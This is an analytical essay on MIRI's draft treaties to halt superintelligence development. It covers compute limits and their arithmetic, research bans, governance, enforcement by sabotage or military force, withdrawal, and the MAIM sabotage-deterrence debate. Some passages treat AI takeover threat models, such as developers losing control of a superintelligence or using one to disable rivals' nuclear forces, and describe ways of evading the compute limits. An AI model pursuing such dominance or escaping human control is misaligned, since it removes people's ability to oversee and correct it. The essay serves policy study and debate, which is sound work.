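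Owners could keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. This duty would affect very few individuals, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so a host state would have to inspect university campuses as well as cloud companies.

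The time a run takes is

time = FLOP / (number of chips × 990 × 10¹² × utilization),

where utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach. At 50 percent, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the treaty's limits take this long to reach:

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 56 hours | 23 days | 234 days |
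| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 56 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | 56 hours |

The chip limit makes the FLOP limit enforceable by keeping unmonitored clusters so small that breaking the main ban would take years. A developer would need four years with 16 chips, but only 56 hours with 10,000. That is less than half the five days that a member has to explain itself after another member raises a concern. Diplomacy would be far too slow to stop such a run, so the chips would need to be monitored before it started.

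It offers much less protection for the lower thresholds. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass the reporting threshold in about two weeks and the post-training ceiling in under five months. Scher and colleagues admit people could reach the reporting threshold this way, but they think training on this scale poses little risk.

Their own times are shorter, 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume numbers are stored in 8 bits instead of 16. This roughly doubles an H100's speed, and the treaty's definition still counts each of these faster operations in full. A developer might also link ten small groups of chips in different buildings and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 146 days. Both texts forbid members to network small groups like this, and the November agreement also caps a cluster's memory to make training across many sites harder.

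One reader thought the limit needlessly strict. The reader estimated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and concluded that governments could safely allow clusters of about 64, which would still need 50 years if algorithms became ten times as efficient. MIRI replied that they disagreed mostly because it wants to stop runs 500 times smaller, at 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula above, 64 chips would complete a run of that size in a year.

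### Research and whistleblowers

Members would also have to stop some research, even if it used no large computer. The September treaty covers any improvement to the methods for making frontier models, all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning, training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, and better AI chips. The November agreement restricts only work that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification, and it encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modeling.

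An international research division would sort restricted work into topics that governments must monitor and topics they must forbid. Each host state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations and contain accidental discoveries. The state could not fund, teach or publish forbidden work, so a professor who explained a forbidden method in a lecture could create a problem for the government as well as the university.

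Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to frontier development. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency could follow the careers of the researchers at the top companies fairly closely, but it would probably learn of a breakthrough by one of the tens of millions only afterwards.

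Partly for that reason, hosts would have to protect people who report violations, including violations by the host itself. Members would forbid employers and officials to retaliate against whistleblowers or their families, treat confidentiality agreements that silence them as void, and offer them asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself breach the treaty. MIRI's drafters think informants could reveal projects inside military sites that satellites and foreign spies would miss. The NPT has no such protection. The duty is probably hardest to enforce at those military sites. A government hiding an illegal project would have reasons to accuse the engineer who exposed it of spying, and other members might learn of the arrest only after the trial.

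### Who would govern the treaty?

The September treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency similar to the bodies that oversee nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. All members would meet at least once a year and have one vote each. A council of 15 would approve inspections and supervise the agency's staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten would go to elected members from different regions. Unlike in the Security Council, no member would have a veto, so China or the United States could lose a vote on whether inspectors should enter its own territory.

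The November agreement avoids that outcome. Its council would begin with only the United States and China, though they could admit others. Every decision would require both to agree, and either could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. Either government could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Each would also assess compliance separately with its own intelligence services, which would be the main check on the other government.

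A small host state would have considerably more say under the September treaty than under the November agreement. The treaty would give it a vote, a chance of a council seat and the power to block an amendment to the main text. Under the agreement it could recommend changes and might be invited to the council's discussions, but the United States and China could amend the text without it. A country that had accepted the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could later be bound by one of 10²³. It could withdraw, but only by giving up its large clusters of chips.

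Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They expect most other countries to follow once those two have agreed, partly because only members could own large clusters of AI chips. That is plausible for countries that depend on either power. It is harder to see why France or India, which both have nuclear weapons and their own AI companies, would accept American and Chinese inspectors with a veto over their laboratories without getting a vote in return.

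Taiwan, where TSMC is based, poses another difficulty because Beijing does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following Taiwan's practice with nuclear material. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

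The drafters concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and they outline a path toward it in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. The two governments announced a line for reporting incidents in September 2026, which resembles the secure channels, but neither has promised to notify the other of major training runs.

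### Lost benefits and new powers

The most obvious objection is that the world would give up useful technology. MIRI said when announcing the agreement that the halt might have to last decades. The drafters accept this loss, and also that the halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialized ones, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from any other technology.

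That reply is strong if the 10 percent estimate is right and the halt would remove most of that risk. As with the air strikes, though, the measure should be judged by how much of the risk it would remove. A country that joins bears the burden immediately and gains little if a secret project elsewhere succeeds anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. The length of such a halt is less of a problem than it first appears, because governments could end it early. However, both the United States and China would have to agree to lift it, and the power that benefited from the freeze could refuse.

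To comply, a state would have to track chips, monitor training runs and keep records on its AI researchers, and some critics fear what governments would do with these powers. The September treaty allowed international officials to monitor former AI researchers' employment and whereabouts, but the November agreement limited this to employment. Both drafts suggest in a footnote that members might consider treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

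MIRI admits that its plan could help authoritarian governments, but argues that staying on the current course is more dangerous. It warns that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. It also points out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and it proposes narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

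The comparison persuades only readers who expect ASI fairly soon. To someone who thinks ASI is fifty years away, the treaty creates a surveillance system now to prevent a hypothetical dictatorship. The safeguards also depend on the host state's courts. An American researcher could challenge an abusive order, but in a country without independent courts the new agency would be another security service, and the government could cite an international treaty to justify it.

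Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable here, because better algorithms can raise a model's abilities without more chips. Their American precedent is the doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. This precedent is shaky because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the doctrine is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested it. Nuclear weapons research is also much easier to separate from ordinary work, whereas a more efficient way to train a medical model might work equally well for a general one.

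### Would the thresholds keep their meaning?

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objects that training computation measures neither a model's capability nor its risk. Cohere has a commercial interest in looser rules, but MIRI concedes much of the point. MIRI's drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settled for limiting FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

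Better algorithms would weaken both MIRI's limits and Yudkowsky's ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and 0.2 after four. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a limit of 0.2 H100s would cover many of them. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's team found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

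The rate may be much higher than threefold a year. In December 2025 MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match what earlier models could do. At 60-fold a year, the cluster limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about 0.3 within twelve months. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and some catch-up progress probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones. Such training could continue for a while under a treaty, because the larger models would still be in use, but it would help less in developing models that surpass them.

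Another weakness is that the limits cover training but not running a finished model. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if later models could do enough, governments would have to control their use too, which would be much more intrusive. That judgment is more than a year old, and the models a treaty would leave in service are now considerably more capable.

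Both texts allow the agency's head to lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This may keep the thresholds up to date, but each reduction extends the host's duty to monitor to more universities and small companies, and eventually to households. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say it would not be morally desirable to try. The FLOP limits can therefore last only if the research restrictions work, and a host would find those restrictions the hardest of its duties to enforce.

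## What could be done to a state that breaks the treaty or stays outside it?

MIRI's two drafts give other governments a dispute procedure for a member that seems to be cheating, and a right to use force if the procedure fails or is too slow. They could also use force against countries that never joined. MIRI presents these provisions as a way to avoid wars, arguing that governments that understood the danger of superintelligence might attack a suspected project even without a treaty, so a treaty should give them something else to try first.

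### From complaint to finding

Under Article XI of both drafts, if one member believes that a company in another member state is hiding a large training run, it notifies that state's government, the treaty's council and the head of the treaty's technical staff. The accused government has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. They halved the time because AI moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

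If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining member can ask the council to help settle the dispute and can request a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at short notice. Once the council calls for one, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During those hours, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host can reject individual inspectors and need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes that limit.

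The council then decides whether the host broke the treaty. If so, it can impose more monitoring, restrict the host's AI work, order it to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. These last two measures do not oblige any member to impose sanctions or attack. Article XI sets no deadline for the council's decision, so a government that answers on the fifth day can expect more time before any penalty. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is quick enough that members will wait for a ruling before using force, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its own security requires.

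### What Article XII permits

Article XII starts from the claim that self-defense may require states to act before anyone has built ASI. (Whether international law supports this is a separate question.) If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop ASI, or is about to, a member may:

- sabotage the project through a cyber operation;
- intercept or seize clusters of chips;
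- disable or destroy AI hardware by military action;
- physically disable particular facilities that directly support the project.

The action has to be necessary and proportionate, and members should use it only as a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", they have to try other measures first, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing the government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims, and they may not permanently occupy or annex territory. They also have to limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders considerable discretion.

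The attacker must publish a statement at the start or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once the host meets them. It does not have to include the evidence. The action ends when the treaty's officials certify that the activity has stopped, when the host verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

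Afterwards the council reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can apply the same penalties to the attacker as to a state that broke the training limits. These penalties do not include compensation for the host.

MIRI's own descriptions make these limits sound somewhat stricter than they are. Its May 2026 summary says members must refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives. The phrase "last resort" also suggests this, but the article requires only that other approaches come first, without saying how many or for how long. MIRI's essay on countries outside the agreement describes gradual escalation from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. Article XII lists those methods without ranking them, so only the general tests of necessity and proportionality would make an attacker try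 a cyber operation before a missile strike.

### What changed between September and November

The November agreement repeats Article XII almost word for word. In the September treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parties "shall minimize" collateral harm, while in the November text they "minimize" it, and most of the other limits change in the same way. Lawyers usually read "shall" as creating a binding duty, so an attacker might argue that the newer limits are weaker. The drafters probably did not intend this, because the November text uses both forms elsewhere. They also corrected the September provision that attacks would end when "AIAI", a body the treaty does not create, verified that the threat was gone. In the November text, the coalition, meaning the members together, verifies this instead.

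The change in who reviews an attack matters much more, because it leaves a small host state with much less protection even though the review clause itself hardly changed. The September council reports its review to all parties. The November agreement drops the report and leaves the review to the United States and China, which must both agree on the finding. Under that agreement, if American aircraft bombed the wrong data center, the council could censure the United States only with American consent.

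### Who may attack, and on what evidence

The drafts presume that any unauthorized run above the limits is an attempt to build ASI, so evidence of an oversized run is enough to satisfy Article XII. The attacker need not show the model's purpose or abilities. A hospital's medical model would count if training it took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, although bombing the hospital's data center would be hard to defend as proportionate. The presumption does not cover chips alone, so if an undeclared cluster is idle or only running old models, an attacker needs other evidence that its owner means to build ASI.

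Any member may decide on its own that the evidence is credible and act on it before the council rules. The obvious reason is that the training run might finish before a vote. But neither draft defines "credible", so in practice the decision falls to whichever capable government is most frightened or most hostile to the host.

Countries that never joined the treaty and countries that have left it are both possible targets. As a precedent for acting against a former member, Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, three years after the country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That precedent covers only part of what they propose, because the Security Council acted collectively and chose sanctions, while Article XII would let one government send bombers.

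### A 56-hour run outside the treaty

A private company in a country outside the treaty might start training a large model from scratch on its cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which it had previously rented out for ordinary cloud computing. At 50 percent utilization, the run would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours. The table shows how far the run would get by each deadline if the host country were a member and another member complained in the first minute.

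| Hours since start | Computation so far | Deadline for a member state |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP | Open the site, if the council called for an inspection at once |
| 36 | 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP | Acknowledge the complaint |
| 56 | 10²⁴ FLOP | None (the run crosses the limit) |
| 120 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Clarify the matter |

The host's explanation would be due 64 hours after the run crossed the limit. Inspectors could count on entering in time only if the council called for a visit within the first 32 hours. If nobody noticed the run until hour 20, even the acknowledgment would not be due until the run crossed the limit. The company could also save time by further training a downloaded model, which would cross the lower ceiling for post-training in 5.6 hours.

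These deadlines do not apply to the host in this example, because Article XI covers only disputes between members. The council may ask a non-member for information, but the host has not promised to reply or to admit inspectors. A government that wanted to stop the run would therefore go straight to Article XII and would almost certainly call the situation time-sensitive. It could then skip sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and the appeal to the Security Council, and publish its statement after the attack. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but only the attacker would judge beforehand whether it was.

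The attacker could also strike without warning the host. This is a serious gap, because the host's ministers may not know about the run and could probably have its power cut off faster than an attacker could prepare an air strike. In Yudkowsky's April 2026 example, diplomats warn North Korea first. A lawyer could argue that force is not necessary if nobody has warned the government, but negotiators would do better to require the warning in the article itself.

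This may also not be much of an emergency. The company could break the rule in 56 hours, but it may need much longer to build something dangerous. At 10²⁴ FLOP, its model would have used a third as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, which has been public since December 2024. The cluster would need more than three weeks to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, as GPT-4 did, which leaves enough time for an ultimatum and a visit. MIRI's uncertainty about where the danger begins is a good reason for a low limit on unsupervised training, but a much weaker reason for an air strike as soon as a company passes that limit.

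Other governments would probably have had earlier chances to act. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers of about this size, and building one takes months. If the services found it during construction, governments would have time for diplomacy and sanctions, and the emergency exception would not apply. A cluster that has done harmless work for years and is suddenly put to a different use is harder to deal with. A nervous government might want to destroy it while it was still harmless, but Article XII would forbid this unless there was credible evidence that someone was about to misuse it.

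### Pretexts and mistakes

A rival could use an accusation of illegal training as a pretext for destroying data centers that the host's banks and armed forces depend on. The list of forbidden motives does little to prevent this, because an attacker can hide its real motive. The public statement is more useful, because a government that has named a particular cluster as its target will find it hard to justify bombing anything else, such as a port.

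Scher and colleagues reply that states already carry out attacks of this kind, and that an explicit article at least attaches conditions to them. They cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon, reportedly American and Israeli, that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Their other examples are the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. These cases show that governments attack weapons programs without a treaty like this one. In 2003, however, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. A rule like Article XII would have forbidden overthrowing the government, but it might well have permitted air strikes on the suspected sites, since many officials found the intelligence credible.

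Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that five of 100 data centers outside the treaty are training forbidden models. If an intelligence service flags 90 percent of the guilty sites and 10 percent of the innocent ones, it will flag on average 4.5 guilty sites and 9.5 innocent ones. About two out of three attacks based on those reports would hit the wrong target. If a second service with the same error rates had to confirm each report independently, about four guilty sites and one innocent site would remain. Requiring a second member's agreement would therefore prevent many mistaken attacks, though it would take some time. It would probably prevent fewer than these figures suggest, because allied services often rely on the same sources.

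### Leaving the treaty

A host that fears such mistakes might want to leave. Both drafts allow a member to withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, wording found in several arms control treaties. During that year, it must help the other members ensure that it cannot train dangerous AI. It must hand over or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. For South Korea, this would include the equipment in Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories. After leaving, the country could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they found in earlier treaties, but argue that they are justified because one country's departure could set off a race.

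A former member would be worse off than a country that never joined, because the country that never joined would keep the chips it already has. This gives a government with many chips and some doubts about the treaty a reason to stay out, even though it would be cut off from new supplies.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a much easier exit. This July 2026 workshop paper assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to a ceiling on training computation, while some less capable countries remain outside. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, so Finke expects them to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out and to be more likely to cheat on one that leaves them too little freedom. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the ceiling.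 These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction started would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

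MIRI's drafters worry that the departing state will become the threat, so they use the notice period to disarm it. Finke worries instead that members will remain bound by the ceiling while an outsider catches up. The appropriate notice period therefore depends on whether members can stop outsiders from catching up. Finke accepts this and would not recommend any withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

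None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey defines when its purpose has been achieved and it can end. They mainly regulate early withdrawals, some of which caused lasting disputes. Many governments still do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, for example. A fixed end date would avoid such disputes, but companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for larger training runs. A five-year term would also be far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

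### Reasons to hide or arm

The threat of attack gives some governments a reason to conceal their chips. The register of declared sites would also give any future attacker a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count concentration as an advantage, since concentrated chips are easier to watch and to disable if a member cheats. But a government that expects false accusations may scatter its chips, bury them or surround them with air defenses. In its essay on non-members, MIRI adds that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other governments that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence themselves.

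The same essay offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. But a ruler who compared the two would probably draw the wrong lesson, that a nuclear arsenal is worth the sanctions. North Korea left the NPT and endured heavy sanctions, but it built nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed its reactors. Iran was still a member, and had no nuclear weapons, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

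MIRI proposes making membership attractive enough that few countries stay out. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses, and richer countries would help poorer ones with technical advice and the costs of monitoring. Outsiders would lose chip supplies and face import bans on their AI services. These terms would probably persuade most countries to join, since few could build frontier models anyway. They are less likely to persuade a government that wants AI mainly for its own security and distrusts the members.

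### The comparison with a wartime coalition

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the agreement by comparing it to alliances that rivals formed against a common enemy. The Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Similarly, the United States and China would put aside their rivalry to prevent superintelligence. MIRI accepts that this could be expensive, noting that at its peak the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of annual GDP.

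The comparison explains the treatment of outsiders better than the NPT does, because if the members are defending themselves against a common danger, it matters less that the host never agreed to the treaty. It also exposes a disagreement within MIRI's case. The commentary on Article XII calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", but *The Coalition*, published by the same team, argues that deterrence cannot work on everyone because some powerful actors will pursue superintelligence whatever the risks. The two positions are consistent only if threats restrain most governments and the coalition uses force against the rest, which would be the governments most willing to fight back.

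MIRI concedes that a critic could reasonably deny that the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat, and it expects the threat to become clearer with time. Such a coalition may also not last long enough, since the halt might have to last for decades and none of the seven coalitions on MIRI's list survived for much more than ten years. Some partners also turned on each other before they had beaten the common enemy. In January 1941, Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while both sides were at war with Japan.

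### Hosts too powerful to punish

Under the November agreement, the United States and China could each veto any finding against themselves. The September treaty would let a majority of the council rule against either country, but that country could ignore the ruling unless others were willing to impose painful sanctions or risk a war. Article XII of the November agreement partly gets around the veto by letting either country act without the council. The agreement could therefore permit an American strike on a Chinese data center that starts a nuclear war.

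There would also be little time to respond, because a superpower with 100,000 H100s in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving existing chips in use may make it too easy for a country to break out of the agreement. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the services the chips provide.

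They suggest some alternatives for negotiators who want stronger guarantees. The two powers could install kill switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses. They could also place important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them if either power withdrew. The draft requires none of these, though it lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method. The council would control remote deactivation, so each power could veto its use against itself.

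Finke assumes that no such switches exist. Without them, the great powers would have few material reasons to comply, and the main deterrent would be the damage that cheating would do to their reputations. A good reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with other states, and a government that believed it was about to build superintelligence might not expect to need other states. To stop such a government, its rival would have to rely on threatening to sabotage the project, much as it would without a treaty.

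## Would the threat of mutual sabotage make states restrain their AI projects?

A superpower that broke a treaty, or never signed one, would still have to worry about sabotage by its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposed a system of deterrence based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

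The threat of sabotage makes a host state answerable without a treaty, an inspection or a ruling. Its rivals threaten assets that it values, and it has to restrain the companies on its territory to protect them. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper on possible AI futures, the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

### Why rivals would fear a bid for dominance

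A foreign superintelligence could threaten a country's survival even if it worked as intended. Its developers' government might use it to invent weapons far faster than anyone else, and perhaps to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the developers lost control of it, every country would be in danger, including the developers' allies. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rivals to act without waiting to see which happens.

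Supporters of deterrence by sabotage think a country is most likely to pull far ahead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubted that any country would get a large lead. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that a recursion could quickly make such a gap decisive. They quoted Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month gap would equal five years of ordinary progress.

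Even a large lead might not bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney note that the lagging country could steal the leader's model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney adds that even a superintelligent attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the political scientist Erica Lonergan presents MAIM as an example of the hype about how military AI will affect deterrence.

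But governments could act on a mistaken fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that China or Russia might start a preventive war if it believed that American AI threatened its survival, whether or not the belief was true. They add that researchers disagree greatly about how likely this is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, an American research institute, sees little sign of such fear so far. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not see China approaching a decisive disadvantage, and that they consider the spread of AI through the economy at least as important as having the most capable model. If he is right, Beijing has little reason to begin sabotage yet, although a sudden breakthrough could change that.

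### From espionage to physical attack

The paper arranges possible responses on an escalation ladder. The ladder begins with espionage, which a government uses to learn how far its rival has got. It then moves through covert sabotage that degrades a training run, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers and the power plants that supply them. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. Physical attacks are a last resort. Starting low gives the host a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

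Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will do some of this whatever anyone recommends, because intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. The paper's other proposals aim to make this rivalry less dangerous. Governments would:

- tell one another which AI projects they would sabotage and how their response might grow;
- keep discussing those limits as the technology changes;
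- avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation;
- open data centers to inspection, partly by AI systems, and let others verify where chips are.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that a government that wants MAIM to work should build data centers far from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack kills fewer people, and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. A government that avoids heavy protection, however, deliberately leaves very expensive property exposed.

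That advice conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory that foreign intelligence services can enter may also be easier for criminals to rob. An intermediate level of security might keep out criminals but not the best state hackers, though nobody has shown that it would continue to do so as AI systems became better at hacking.

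### A forecast and a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they stabilize the resulting standoff. The recommendation could be wrong even if the prediction is right, because two countries might drift into threatening each other's data centers when both would be safer if neither did.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims about an American project and a Chinese rival. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and, if they do, 60 percent likely that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

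0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. It would be 51 percent if each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, and under 13 percent if each had a 50 percent chance. The result may also be too low, because the second claim requires actual attacks. If the threat worked so well that the United States never raced and China never struck, MAIM would have succeeded, but the multiplication would not count that outcome.

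In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 MIRI essay that gives his personal views, David Abecassis questioned the prediction. Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's November agreement, asked why, apart from export controls, neither country was already using threats or sabotage to stop the other's progress. Covert operations may have escaped notice, and the technology may not yet have frightened anyone enough. But a prediction that states will act once they are frightened enough is hard to test until they do.

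Whether governments should want a MAIM regime depends on what they would get without one. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown by the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Someone who thinks developers will almost certainly lose control of superintelligence without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get the slowdown. Someone who expects developers to keep control, and dreads nuclear winter or sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party, will probably prefer the race. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence the best option, but their recommendation relies heavily on their forecast that a race would provoke sabotage anyway.

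### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each nuclear power protects enough weapons to devastate its enemy even after a surprise attack. A state that has built superintelligence, however, might be able to prevent retaliation, so its rivals would have to attack while the project is unfinished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produces a bomb.

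*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula that shows what the AI race lacks. For *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if its prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where I is the fixed cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.2, the prize has to exceed 405. If retaliation would do twice the damage, it has to exceed 805. In the paper's model of the AI race, the size of the disaster does not affect the decision at all, because a country that waits is just as exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival. MAIM is an attempt to change this. A state that can disable its rival's project can afford to wait.

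Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear trigger, the ability to see an attack coming, knowledge of who launched it, and a shared understanding of the situation. They consider it uncertain whether MAIM has the other three, which are retaliatory forces that would survive, a retaliatory strike that would succeed, and weapons that do not act on their own.

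Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that it does not need retaliatory forces that survive a first strike, because it does not rely on retaliation. Nor does it need attribution, since sabotage can damage a project just as badly when nobody knows who did it. This answers some of the objections, but a clear trigger matters more for MAIM than for MAD, because a government that acts first is relying on a forecast rather than responding to an attack that has already happened. Mazarr goes further and says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his account, peace lasted because neither superpower could profit from striking first, while MAIM would make striking first the normal response to danger.

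### Drawing a red line

Deterrence succeeds only under several conditions, which Abecassis takes partly from Mazarr's earlier work. There must be a red line that a state has to cross before it can do what its rivals fear, and the rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state must believe that its rivals are able and willing to carry out their threat. It must also stand to lose more from the threatened response than it would gain by crossing the line, and its government must be one that weighs losses against gains at all.

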